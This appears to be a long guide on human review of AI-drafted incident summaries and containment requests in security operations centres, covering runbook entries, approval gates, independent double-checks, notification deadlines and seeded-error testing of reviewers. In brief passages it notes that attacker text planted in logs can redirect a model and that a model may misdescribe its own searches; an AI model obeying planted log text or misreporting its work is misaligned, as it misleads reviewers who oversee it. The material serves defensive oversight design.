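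Most tools that draft incident summaries or sort security alerts probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. Annex III includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but the Act's introductory text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A tool that also controls safety equipment at a power plant could be high-risk. So could one that evaluates employees' behaviour to find insider threats, because Annex III also covers some monitoring of workers. A company with such a tool needs legal advice. For other teams, Article 26 is still a sensible standard because it requires that reviewers have authority and support as well as training.

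Workforce frameworks can help a team write these abilities into job descriptions. The NICE framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes cybersecurity work as tasks, knowledge and skills, and groups them into roles that include incident response. SANS found that 56% of organisations used either NICE or its European counterpart, ECSF, to define security roles, up from 46% in 2025.

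The 2017 edition of the NICE framework lists skills for incident responders such as preserving evidence, using tools that correlate security events, and assessing damage. These are useful for investigating without AI and for tracing claims, but the list doesn't include judging when to doubt an AI draft or refusing to sign one. Later editions revised the skill statements, so a team should start from the current list and add any of the five abilities missing from it. The framework doesn't set a pass mark for a team's tool. A job description might therefore include the statement "Can identify material errors and omissions in an AI-drafted incident summary by comparing it with the original logs", with the team's own test as the evidence.

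## Writing the check into a runbook

A reviewer who has passed every test still needs to know, during a shift, which drafts to check, how long to spend on them and what to do if they can't reach anyone else. A runbook can answer these questions before an incident, but many teams use AI without one. According to Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a security vendor's page on a survey separate from Bromiley's, 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. If both percentages refer to all SOCs, 43% use AI without a defined workflow, more than half of those that use it. If the 36% refers only to SOCs that use AI, that share is larger. A defined workflow doesn't have to include a check, so the share of SOCs with a written review step may be smaller than 36%.

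### The parts of a usable step

A written check first defines when it is required. The team can require it for every AI draft, or only when someone is about to act on a draft or send it. Checking every draft is simpler, but reviewers spend time on text that nobody will use. Checking before use avoids this and also covers an analyst who copies advice from a chat window and types the command by hand. It is the better default, provided that closing an alert counts as acting on a draft.

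The runbook also has to specify who may sign. A named expert may know the systems best but won't always be available, so a role such as "any qualified reviewer on shift" is easier to fill. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) lists the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment as a usual part of an incident policy. It also notes that senior leaders may keep the decision on high-impact actions, such as shutting down a critical service. If an outside company runs the SOC, the contract should state its authority to act.

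A team can list the minimum evidence to check or let the reviewer choose it. Reviewers who choose can adapt to an unusual case, but under pressure they may only read the draft. A test with nurses supports using a list. In *Checking it twice* (2010), White and colleagues planted errors in simulated chemotherapy and found that nurses caught more of them with step-by-step instructions than with general reminders. Adding an instruction to check the patient's identity raised detection of identity errors by 65 percentage points. Detection still ranged from 0% to 90% across types of error, so a list should set a minimum and leave the reviewer free to check more.

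A time limit can start when the AI makes its request or when a reviewer opens it. Starting when the reviewer opens it is fairer to reviewers, but a request could go unopened all night, so for containment, the limit must start at the request. The approval should also expire, since the situation may change before anyone uses it.

If no reviewer answers, whether the system holds an action or carries it out should depend on the action. Holding it keeps services running but gives an intruder more time, while carrying it out gives the intruder less time but can interrupt services. The system can isolate an ordinary laptop once software has confirmed the target, but it has to wait for a person before wiping a machine. Until a reviewer answers, a summary should remain a draft, and an alert that needs review should remain open.

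Rejecting a draft should take little work, because in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply corrections. But a rejection without a reason forces the next analyst to start again. A reasonable compromise is to ask the person rejecting the draft for a reason from a short list and a link to one record, and to give the remaining work to someone else.

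The record of a check can be just a name and a time, or include the evidence as well. NIST recommends recording the actions people take during an investigation, protecting the integrity of those records and limiting who can see them. Software can save most of the record automatically, including the original draft and the logs the reviewer opened. The reviewer should also write one line about what each log showed, because opening a log doesn't prove that anyone understood it.

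The last part is the check after an emergency action. Setting a fixed time for it is safer than waiting until the incident is over. Waiting gives reviewers more information, but a wrongly isolated laptop could stay offline for days. NIST similarly suggests considering how long a containment measure should last, and gives the example of an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours.

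### Why the system should hold the action

Putting "Do not isolate a machine without approval" in the model's instructions is the easiest way to require approval, but it does not guarantee that the model will comply. A model can fail to follow an instruction, and text that an attacker has planted in a log may cause it to do something else. Someone could also delete the rule by accident while editing the prompt to rearrange the report's layout. In the university SOC, analysts could edit the AI assistant's prompt, and 55 of the 108 tickets ran under a prompt that an analyst had written.

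Banstola and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the assistant call only a fixed set of read-only functions. A run that went wrong wasted an investigation but could not change any system.

An AI system that proposes containment needs a similar separation. Its account can file a request but has no permission to carry it out. A separate program holds that permission and runs the command only if an authenticated reviewer has approved the same action and target. If anyone changes the target, the approval lapses. The AI system must not be able to create approvals or use a reviewer's account. A model that ignores its instructions can still make a bad request, but the machine stays online until a reviewer approves it.

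The gate can ensure that an authorised person approved the action, but not that the person checked anything. It also doesn't stop an administrator from following AI advice by hand, which is how the harm at Meta occurred. The runbook therefore has to apply to people as well as software, and staff should put AI-suggested commands through the same queue wherever their tools allow it.

Government guidance supports an approval step but doesn't always call for a person to perform it. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), an initial preliminary draft, suggests requiring human approval or policy-based checks for network changes and uses of privilege that an AI system initiates. It also includes human review in the validation of incident reports and recommends that people compare AI estimates of an incident's scope with ground truth. The Australian guidance on AI agents goes further and recommends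 human approval when the stakes are high.

The older NIST guide presents automatic containment as an option to consider, and recommends that incident handlers also be able to choose containment actions by hand. Nelson (2026) notes in a set of NIST slides, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, that the guide does not presume that defenders use AI, so a team can't cite it as a rule for reviewing AI drafts. Its advice to verify that a reported incident occurred still applies, whoever wrote the report.

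### What the draft must supply

A draft that proposes an action should show where the AI looked, so that reviewers can spend their time checking the evidence. It should name the exact target of the action and link to the original log lines the proposal depends on. It should also list each search with the period it covered and its result, even if the search failed or found nothing. Finally, it should name any relevant sources the AI did not search and give the time of the newest evidence.

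A summary needs a ticket entry number for each claim. For each statement that something did not happen, it also needs the log searched, the time period covered and the search used. Software should fill in these search details from its own records where it can, because a model may describe its searches wrongly. At levels 3 and 4, the screen should show the evidence first and the verdict only after the reviewer has recorded a judgement.

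The university study shows how much presentation can affect analysts' use of an assistant. Two doctoral researchers worked as analysts in the SOC for 14 months and built the assistant around the SOC's existing routine. It searched the same systems as the analysts and wrote reports in the format they already used. During the last four months, six experienced analysts used it on the 108 tickets, and three of them accounted for 100 of those.

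Analysts used the assistant on only three tickets in the first four weeks, before Banstola and colleagues added the screenshots that analysts normally attach to a report. In the last four weeks, analysts ran almost half of the SOC's tickets through the assistant. The screenshots probably helped, but the researchers also revised the report layout, and analysts were getting used to the assistant.

Analysts reused some or all of the draft's text in the closing reports for 98 of the 108 tickets (91%). They agreed with the assistant's verdict in only 67% and kept its recommended action in 69%. None of these figures measures correctness, since a false sentence that an analyst copied counts as reuse.

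Analysts kept drafts written under their own prompts almost intact, with a median reuse score of 98%, compared with 70% under the original prompt. A familiar layout makes evidence easier to find, but it may also make a wrong draft easier to accept. The study can't separate the two effects. Analysts added their own screenshots in 51 tickets, which suggests they often looked beyond what the assistant had given them.

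Banstola and colleagues estimate that the three heaviest users saved 30–50% of their time, based on the analysts' own estimates of how long tickets took by hand.

| Analyst | Own estimate without the assistant | Median time with it | Saving the analyst reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 10–20 minutes | 9.9 minutes | About half |
| A3 | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of case | 7.6 minutes | About 40% |
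| A5 | 8 minutes for a routine ticket, 20–30 for a complex one | 20.6 minutes | 10 minutes per ticket |

The measured times include interruptions, so they may overstate the work. But there was no measured comparison without the assistant, and A5's figures are also consistent with the assistant adding time to routine tickets. A manager should add the time for the check before planning around any saving. On A3's figures, the assistant saved about seven minutes on a typical ticket, so a ten-minute check would take longer than the time saved.

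### An entry for isolating a laptop

A weak runbook entry might read, "Analyst reviews AI output and isolates the host if appropriate." The alternative proposed below is for a level 2 action. Its time limits are judgement calls that a team should adjust after drills.

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI draft proposes isolating one employee laptop. For servers, shared machines and anything on the protected list, use the server entry. |
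| Hold | The console queues the command. The AI can request isolation but has no permission to carry it out. |
| Who may sign | Any qualified reviewer on shift. The reviewer can reject the request without the shift lead's agreement. |
| Draft supplies | The laptop's name and user; links to the deciding log lines; all searches, with periods and results; relevant sources not searched; the time of the newest evidence. |
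| Minimum check | Open the original log line and confirm the laptop, time and activity. Confirm the laptop's user and type in the asset list. Look for planned work in the change calendar. Check for anything new since the draft. |
| Time limit | 10 minutes from the request. Approval covers this laptop only and expires after 15 minutes. |
| No answer | After 5 minutes, page the shift lead. After 10, software isolates the laptop if the asset list confirms that it is an ordinary one and there have been fewer than three automatic isolations in the past hour. Otherwise, software holds the request and pages the incident manager. |
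| Rejection | Select "wrong target", "harmless explanation" or "not enough evidence", and link one record. Another analyst takes over the alert, which stays open until someone completes the entry for closing alerts. The AI cannot repeat the request without new evidence. |
| Record | Software saves the original draft, the logs opened, the decision, names, times and the result of the command. The reviewer adds one line on what the deciding log showed. |
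| After the action | Confirm in the firewall log that the laptop's traffic has stopped. After an automatic isolation, a reviewer completes the minimum check within 30 minutes and releases the laptop if the evidence does not support isolation. The shift lead reviews all remaining isolations at handover. |

An analyst following the weak version of the runbook entry could read the AI's recommendation about HV-02, find it convincing and isolate the server, taking down payroll and the customer website. With the full entry, the analyst would see in the asset list that HV-02 is not a laptop and move the request to the stricter server entry.

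The weak version also leaves the night shift to guess what to do when nobody answers. One responder might wait until morning and another might isolate the machine at once, and both could defend their choice. The limit of three automatic isolations an hour is there because an attacker who learned how to trigger isolations, or a model that misclassified a software update, could otherwise take much of the company offline. If the SOC has nobody on duty at night, someone on call has to do the 30-minute check, or the team should leave automatic isolation off.

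### A second reviewer who has not seen the first answer

Wiping a machine or notifying a regulator is a level 4 step and needs two reviewers. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of wrong drafts. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the error in 9% of wrong drafts (0.3 × 0.3). If the second reviewer always accepts the first one's conclusion, the figure stays at 30% and the second signature only adds delay. Most pairs will fall between 9% and 30%, partly because both reviewers may lack the same log.

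Hospitals have long asked a second nurse to check high-risk medicines. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. A double-check was mandatory for 3,563 of the doses, but only 36 of these (1%) were checked independently. For 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The remaining 6.5% received an incomplete check or none.

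In the study, mandatory checks had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Where checks were optional, doses that received one had fewer errors, though nurses had chosen which doses to check. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes. The rule requiring two people led to thousands of checks, but almost none were independent, so the study can't show whether independent checks work better.

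The nuclear industry has worked out the procedure in more detail. The US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) describes two kinds of verification. In independent verification, a second person checks the equipment's condition separately, after the action. Concurrent verification has two people check before and during the action, which suits actions where a mistake does immediate harm. Wiping a machine can do immediate harm, so both reviewers have to finish before it starts, but software can still keep their judgements separate.

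Evidence on how well nuclear checks work is weaker. In a 1983 handbook on human error in nuclear power plants, Swain and Guttmann estimated that someone checking a colleague's routine work would miss an error about 10% of the time with written materials and 20% without them. Their estimate was 1% when the checker took an active part, such as by making a special measurement. These are expert estimates rather than trial results, but they are a reason to prefer a second reviewer who runs a new query over one who rereads the first reviewer's notes.

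In a SOC, the second reviewer should receive the incident record and the proposed step without the first reviewer's decision or comments. Each reviewer opens the log that the decision depends on and records a judgement before the software shows them the other's. If they disagree, the action waits while the incident manager finds out which fact they disagree about. Asking a colleague "Can you confirm this is FS-11?" is quicker, but the colleague then knows the expected answer before checking the log.

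### Deadlines for notifying authorities

A summary that supports an official notification must pass its checks before a legal deadline. NIST advises organisations to follow the notification laws that apply to them and warns that these laws change often. Four important rules follow.

| Rule | First notice | Later information |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for breaches of personal data | Where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware | In phases, if not all of it is available |
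| NIS2, for significant incidents at essential and important organisations | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware | Fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware; final report a month after that notification |
| DORA, for major incidents at financial companies | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware | Intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice; final report a month after the intermediate one |
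| US Securities and Exchange Commission, for listed companies | Within 4 business days of deciding that the incident is material | Amendment when missing information becomes available |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR notification deadline to 96 hours and requiring companies to notify authorities only of high-risk breaches, so a company should check which version is in force.

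A careful check fits easily into 72 hours. Under DORA, a team that classifies an incident as major at 14:00 has until 18:00 at the latest. It might finish the draft by 14:30, the first review by 15:30, the second by 16:15 and legal approval by 17:00, which leaves an hour in reserve. If the team became aware of the incident 22 hours before classifying it, it has only two hours.

The first notice can be short, because a NIS2 early warning mainly has to state whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. When time is short, the team should make fewer claims and mark the rest as unknown rather than skip the check. The reviewer should also trace when the team became aware of the incident, because a wrong time in the AI draft could cause the company to miss its deadline.

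### An entry for issuing a summary

"Analyst reviews AI-generated summary before distribution" is a weak runbook entry. The fuller entry covers a level 3 summary for managers and adds the level 4 requirements for a regulator.

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone wants to send an AI-drafted incident summary outside the SOC, including by copying it into an email. |
| Hold | The ticketing system labels the text "unverified draft" and blocks sending and export until sign-off. |
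| Who may sign | A qualified reviewer with access to the original logs. For a regulator, a second qualified reviewer who did not work on the case also signs, and the company's legal lead approves the statement. |
| Draft supplies | An entry number for every claim; the log, period and search behind every statement of absence; a list of open questions; the time of the latest ticket entry used. |
| Minimum check | Write the five notes from the incident record before opening the draft. Trace every claim. Look for missing facts. Read any ticket entries added since the draft. |
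| Time limit | 45 minutes from the request for managers. For a regulator, the approved text must be ready an hour before the legal deadline. |
| No answer | The draft stays blocked, and the shift lead finds another reviewer. If a legal deadline is close, the incident manager writes a short notice containing only facts traced to the record, lists the unknowns, and obtains the second review and legal approval. |
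| Rejection | Mark the false, unsupported or missing claims and return the draft to the ticket's owner. Ask for a rewrite if the cause, sequence or current status is wrong. |
| Record | Keep the original draft, the signed version, the five notes, the entry numbers, the reviewers' names and the times. |
| After issue | If a later finding changes a claim, a reviewer checks the correction the same day and sends it to everyone who received the summary. |

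An analyst following the weak version could correct the spelling in the summary of J. Moreno's case, delete a "probably" and send it. The managers would read that there was no evidence of stolen files, although nobody had seen the access log, and would learn nothing about T. Brandt's account. The full entry requires the reviewer to search the record for missing facts, though they might still overlook Brandt's account. If they skipped the search, anyone reading the ticket could see that the five notes were missing.

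The correction step matters because the ticket stays open after managers receive the summary. If the storage team's log arrives the next morning and shows that the attacker opened payroll files, the summary is out of date, even though every claim was accurate when the reviewer signed it. Under the weak version, the analyst's duty ends when the summary is sent, so nobody has to tell the managers what the log showed.

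## Measuring whether the check works

A team can't tell from its sign-off records alone, even thousands of them, how many wrong drafts its reviewers caught. Suppose two reviewers each check 100 drafts, five of which are wrong. One catches four of the wrong drafts and overrides one correct draft. The other catches none and overrides five correct drafts. Both have approved 95 drafts and overridden five, so a manager who counts approvals or overrides will see no difference between them.

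Review times have a similar weakness. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw the AI agent's verdicts spent about as long on the whole queue as those who worked without them. Bono gives averages of 50.5 and 56.9, apparently in minutes, and the difference isn't statistically significant. Yet the groups differed greatly in how many attacks they missed when the agent wrongly called an email benign. A very short review time can show that the check was skipped, since nobody can trace every claim in a long summary in 20 seconds, but a long one may only mean that the reviewer was interrupted.

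### Two rates, and what teams track instead

The two reviewers differ in both catch rate and false alarm rate. The better one caught 80% of the wrong drafts and rejected about 1% of the correct ones, while the other caught none of the wrong drafts and rejected about 5% of the correct ones.

A team should always report the share of errors caught together with the share of correct drafts rejected, because anyone can catch every error by rejecting every draft. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on checking restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Together, the models caught over 99% of the planted errors. But one of them also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and this rose to 96% as the account of the AI's steps became more detailed. A team that uses a second model as a checker therefore needs both rates for that model too.

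In Bromiley's SANS survey, respondents most often tracked their AI tools' time and cost savings (45%). Only 25% tracked recall, the share of real threats that the AI catches, and 17% formally tracked its false-positive rate. More (41%) tracked the reduction in false-positive alerts, but a tool that wrongly closed every alert would also achieve that. Even together, these measures would not show a team how well its reviewers perform, because they concern only the tool.

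The most common ways of validating the tools were periodic reviews (52%) and incident post-mortems (49%). A post-mortem can explain an error that someone noticed, but nobody holds one for a wrongly closed alert that was never connected with an attack.

### Running a seeded-error test

To calculate either rate, a team has to know which drafts are wrong. It seldom knows this in live work, so it needs a test with seeded errors.

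The organiser starts with closed incidents whose logs still exist and whose outcome is well established. Someone who knows the case checks a draft line by line and corrects any errors. The organiser then copies everything to a system with no connection to live tools, removes the final verdict and any later notes that reveal it, and assigns each case to reviewers who didn't work on it.

Next, the organiser makes a wrong version of some drafts by changing only one fact in each. In the summary of J. Moreno's case, for example, "had sent three messages" could become "had not yet sent any messages". Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, recommends such matched pairs for testing AI systems, because if the tone or length also changes, nobody can tell what the reviewer reacted to. The errors should include every kind the tool makes, especially omissions and wrong benign verdicts, and range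 from obvious to subtle. A second person should confirm that a reviewer could find each error from the available evidence.

The proportion of wrong drafts in a test matters because people find more errors when they expect more. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of ordinary trials. Students missed fewer Ts in those trials when the researchers added either 50 trials that all contained a T or a block of 50 in which half did, with feedback after each trial. Later experiments suggested that the extra trials worked by making the target seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets that resembled the added ones. Searching for letters is very different from reading incident summaries, but the results suggest that a test in which half the drafts are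 wrong will overstate the catch rate in daily work. Like the spacecraft experiment, they also support including every kind of error in the test.

Testing with a realistic proportion of errors takes a lot of drafts, but a team can share them. If 5% of drafts are wrong, ten reviewers could check 400 drafts with 20 errors over three months. At 12 minutes a draft, this would take each reviewer a little under 40 minutes a week. The result measures only the team's performance as a whole. To assess one person, the organiser needs a test with more errors, like the final test in the training programme, and should treat its result as optimistic.

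*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, spreads each paper's 12 planted errors across three copies and leaves a fourth copy clean. A SOC could similarly plant just one error in each wrong summary. A summary with several errors would be easier to reject, and the reviewer might miss most of them and still get credit for rejecting it.

Reviewers should know that the team tests the check with altered drafts, but not which drafts are wrong or how many. Correct and altered drafts need the same layout, and the person handing them out shouldn't know which is which.

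A rejection counts as a catch only if the reviewer identifies the planted error or another real one. If a reviewer finds a real mistake in a supposedly correct draft, the organiser has to correct the answer key instead of recording a false alarm. Noticing an error and repairing it need separate scores, because a reviewer can spot a wrong time in a summary but leave in place a conclusion that depended on it. In a chemistry exercise that Lavinda gave ChatGPT, it recognised that 2.75 litres should have been 2.75 millilitres but kept the wrong yield it had calculated from the larger amount.

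Recording which logs the reviewer opened also helps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes between whether the relevant signs are accessible and whether the person can detect them. Training won't help a reviewer catch an error if they never had access to the log that exposes it.

Unlike in training, feedback should wait until everyone has finished the round, since early feedback would reveal how common the errors are.

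### A test with planted errors in education

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) report a test of this kind in a different field. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten qualities without AI. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers warned them that EduPanel could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some of its scores were planted errors, each at least two points away from the real score.

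The researchers changed 34 scores and later excluded eight because the planted error was not clearly identifiable from the video. The experts disagreed with the AI on 44% of the remaining planted errors and on 10% of its correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A team could therefore raise its catch rate by planting larger errors, so results from different rounds are comparable only if the errors are about equally hard to catch.

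Experts changed their own rating in 21% of cases when the AI's score was a planted error and in 17% when it was correct. These rates are so close that a manager who saw only them could hardly have known that the experts were detecting anything. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a problematic output without changing their own rating. This can be reasonable, because the experts had already scored the videos, and someone who distrusts the AI's score has good reason to keep their own. In a SOC where reviewers record a judgement before seeing the AI's verdict, the software should therefore record whether they disagree with the draft as well as whether they changed their minds.

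The study's method is a better model for security teams than its percentages. Teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, and the experts agreed only moderately with one another when they scored without AI. One researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. More than a quarter of the displayed scores were planted, which may have made the experts more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work.

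### Live seeding and replay

Planting errors in live work would test reviewers under real conditions, and airports already do something similar. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that adds stored images of weapons and bombs to X-rays of real passengers' bags. Many airports use each security officer's detection rate to decide who needs retraining. At the airport in the study, officers detected 88% of the added images.

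Fifty-one officers rated 600 of these images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. An officer who learns to recognise badly inserted images can score well without getting better at finding weapons. Reviewers could likewise score well on seeded drafts by noticing changes in wording, if the organiser's phrasing differs from the tool's.

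The airport system can reveal a fake weapon as soon as the officer responds. In a SOC, a planted recommendation could lead someone to isolate a real server, and a planted summary could reach a manager or mislead the next responder who opens the ticket. Reviewers might also neglect a real intrusion while investigating a fake one. Replaying closed incidents is therefore the safer default. A team that still wants to plant drafts in live work should restrict them to low-risk alerts, block every resulting action and export, and reveal and delete each planted draft once the reviewer has decided.

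Replaying old incidents leaves out some of the conditions that cause mistakes, such as interruptions and a growing queue. It also removes some sources of help, such as phoning the laptop's owner while the event is recent. Reviewers may also be more suspicious in a test. *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography* notes that readers of breast X-rays tend to recall more patients in test sets than in ordinary screening. A replay could therefore overstate both the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

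Test results can still be useful evidence about real work. In *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, 41 readers' sensitivity on a test set correlated at 0.69 with the later change in their cancer detection rate (1 would be a perfect correlation). That is fairly strong, but the study compared test scores with the change in detection rate, not the rate itself, so it doesn't show that a reviewer who catches 80% of errors in a replay will catch 80% on shift.

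### Separating ability from readiness to reject

A reviewer may miss errors because they can't tell wrong drafts from correct ones, or because they reject a draft only when they are very suspicious of it. Signal detection theory separates these causes. It assumes that each draft raises some level of suspicion in the reviewer, and that wrong drafts raise more on average, though the levels for wrong and correct drafts overlap a lot. *Sensitivity* (*d′*) is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The *decision threshold* (*c*) is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer rejects a draft, measured from the midpoint between the averages. A positive threshold means the reviewer needs more suspicion than the midpoint to reject a draft.

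Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas, where *H* is the catch rate and *F* the false alarm rate:

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]*

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. In spreadsheets, it is called NORM.S.INV. Among the emails that Microsoft's agent labelled benign, *H* is the share of attacks that analysts called malicious, and *F* is the share of harmless emails that they called malicious.

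| | Verdict shown | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, *H* | 54% | 83% |
| False alarm rate, *F* | 14% | 35% |
| *z*(*H*) | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| *z*(*F*) | −1.08 | −0.39 |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Decision threshold, *c* | 0.49 | −0.28 |

Sensitivity was similar in the two groups, but the threshold was much higher when analysts saw the verdict. If the control group had kept its sensitivity and adopted the other group's threshold, its catch rate would have fallen from 83% to about 57%, close to the other group's 54%. The benign verdict seems mainly to have made analysts more willing to say "benign", without making them much worse at telling attacks from harmless emails. Hiding the verdict until analysts have recorded their own might therefore help more than further training in recognising phishing.

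Benk and Miller found a comparable pattern in an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a set of words contained a given theme. AI recommendations, which were right 70% of the time, shifted participants' thresholds but did not significantly affect their accuracy or sensitivity. A team that tracks only accuracy would miss such a shift. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on their thresholds.

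A higher threshold is sometimes justified. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people take advice from AI, accepting more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. The Microsoft analysts knew that 95% of benign verdicts were correct, so some extra willingness to agree was reasonable. Whether 0.49 was too high depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm.

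These calculations pool rates across many analysts, which can understate sensitivity when their thresholds differ. Suppose two reviewers each have a sensitivity of 2, but one has a threshold of −1 and the other of 1. Their average catch rate is 74% and their average false alarm rate is 26%, which give a sensitivity of only 1.3. Each analyst in the Microsoft trial saw only one wrong benign verdict, so nobody can calculate individual sensitivities to check for this problem. The formulas also assume that suspicion varies by the same amount for wrong drafts as for correct ones.

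The effect on sensitivity is also statistically uncertain. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts it anywhere between a fall of 0.7 and a rise of 0.4, so a real loss of ability is possible. The change in threshold is much clearer, at roughly 0.5 to 1.0, but the two groups saw their emails in different orders, which may have caused part of that change.

When a reviewer catches every error, the proportion caught needs a small adjustment because *z*(100%) is infinite. The usual adjustment adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21. The false alarm rate gets the same adjustment.

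### How many errors a test needs

A reviewer who catches 15 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 75%, but another 20 errors could easily give a different result. The Wilson formula, which works well for small samples, gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

*[p + k²/2n ± k × √(p(1−p)/n + k²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + k²/n)*

Here *p* is the measured rate, *n* the number of errors and *k* is 1.96.

| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
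|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53–89% |
| 30 of 40 | 75% | 60–86% |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 66–82% |

With 20 errors, a team can tell a good reviewer from a very poor one, but it can't rank someone who caught 15 above someone who caught 12. Even a perfect score of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate of about 84%. The interval for the false alarm rate depends on the number of correct drafts. Four false alarms among 40 correct drafts (10%) could reflect a true rate from 4% to 23%.

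The formula assumes that each answer is separate evidence. If ten reviewers all check the same two wrong drafts, the team has 20 answers but has learned about only two errors, one of which may be unusually easy to catch. It is better to spread 20 different errors among them.

### Checking work that reviewers have signed

Seeded tests cover only the errors that somebody thought to plant. To find others, a team can take a random sample of signed drafts each month and have someone recheck them against the original record, without seeing the first reviewer's notes. The sample should include closed alerts as well as summaries, with extra cases from levels 3 and 4, where errors do the most harm. (The team then has to weight the results before it calculates an overall rate.)

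The team should recheck both the original AI draft and the signed version, because the signed version alone shows how many errors remain but not how many the reviewers removed. Suppose 100 drafts originally contained 10 serious errors, and four are still there after sign-off. The reviewers caught 60% of the errors, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%. The team should also recheck a sample of rejected drafts to find correct drafts that reviewers rejected by mistake, since these don't appear among the signed ones.

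The people doing the recheck miss errors as well. Two of them can estimate how many by working separately on the same batch. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, and eight appear on both lists. Together they have found 14 different errors. The first person found eight of the second's ten, which suggests a catch rate of 80%. If 12 errors are 80% of the total, the total is 15:

*12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15*

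About one error has therefore escaped both of them. The estimate is rough, because an overlap of seven would have given 17.

The calculation also assumes that one person finding an error doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. In practice, both tend to find the obvious errors and miss the same hard ones. If five more errors were visible only in VPN logs that neither person can open, the calculation would still give 15 when the true number was 20. The result is therefore best treated as a minimum. If the two compare notes while working, the overlap grows and the estimate falls further. The estimate can be too high only if they look for different things, such as when one focuses on times and the other on omissions.

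Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, provides an example of shared blind spots among AI reviewers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, while all of them together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions. Adding more reviewers helped a great deal, but it didn't remove the gap that matters most in incident summaries. (Litvak did not measure false alarms, which could also have grown with each added system.)

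### Comparing checked drafts with unaided work

A high catch rate doesn't prove that checking AI drafts is better than working without AI. To find out, a team can randomly divide closed cases among three procedures: the AI draft with no review, the AI draft with the normal check, and an analyst working from the record alone. A judge who doesn't know which procedure produced each result then counts the errors and omissions, and the team adds up the time each procedure took.

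If checked drafts are no better than unreviewed ones, the check isn't working. If they are worse than the analysts' own work, using the AI reduces accuracy, and the team has to decide whether the time saved justifies the loss.

The separate group without AI is essential. In the EduPanel study, the average error in experts' scores, measured against the reference, fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's comments. But no group scored the videos a second time without AI, so part of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

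*Beyond AI advice* also models an alternative in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person settles disagreements. If each person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the final decision is right about 93% of the time and the second person reviews 26% of the cases. Real mistakes are rarely independent, so a team should test this on its own cases before adopting it.

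### Retesting after a change

When a vendor replaces the model, or someone rewrites the prompt or connects a new log, the drafts may contain fewer but different errors, and earlier results no longer apply. The team should run the new version on a fixed set of closed cases, check those drafts for errors, and build the next seeded test from what it finds. The team should keep a few of the old planted errors so that it can compare rounds, but no reviewer should get the same case twice.

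A better model doesn't guarantee safer sign-offs. If errors become rarer but harder to spot, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them, so the number of errors left in signed work is a more important comparison than the catch rate.

For each round, the team needs to keep the exact text of the correct and altered versions, the evidence for the right answer, the name of whoever verified it, and the model version, settings and date. Lavinda recommends a similar record. Her test used the free public version of ChatGPT, which did not show which model it was using, so nobody can tell whether a later run uses the same one. A security team should ask its vendor for advance notice of model changes. If the vendor won't provide it, a small monthly test is a reasonable substitute.

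### When results should change the check

The responses below are proposals. What counts as a high or low rate depends on the harm that an error would do.

| Result | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors caught, few false alarms | Reviewers approve too readily | Hide the verdict until they record a judgement, and require the deciding log line |
| Few errors caught, many false alarms | Reviewers can't tell wrong drafts from correct ones | Give them the missing logs or more training, and have a second person sign until they pass a retest |
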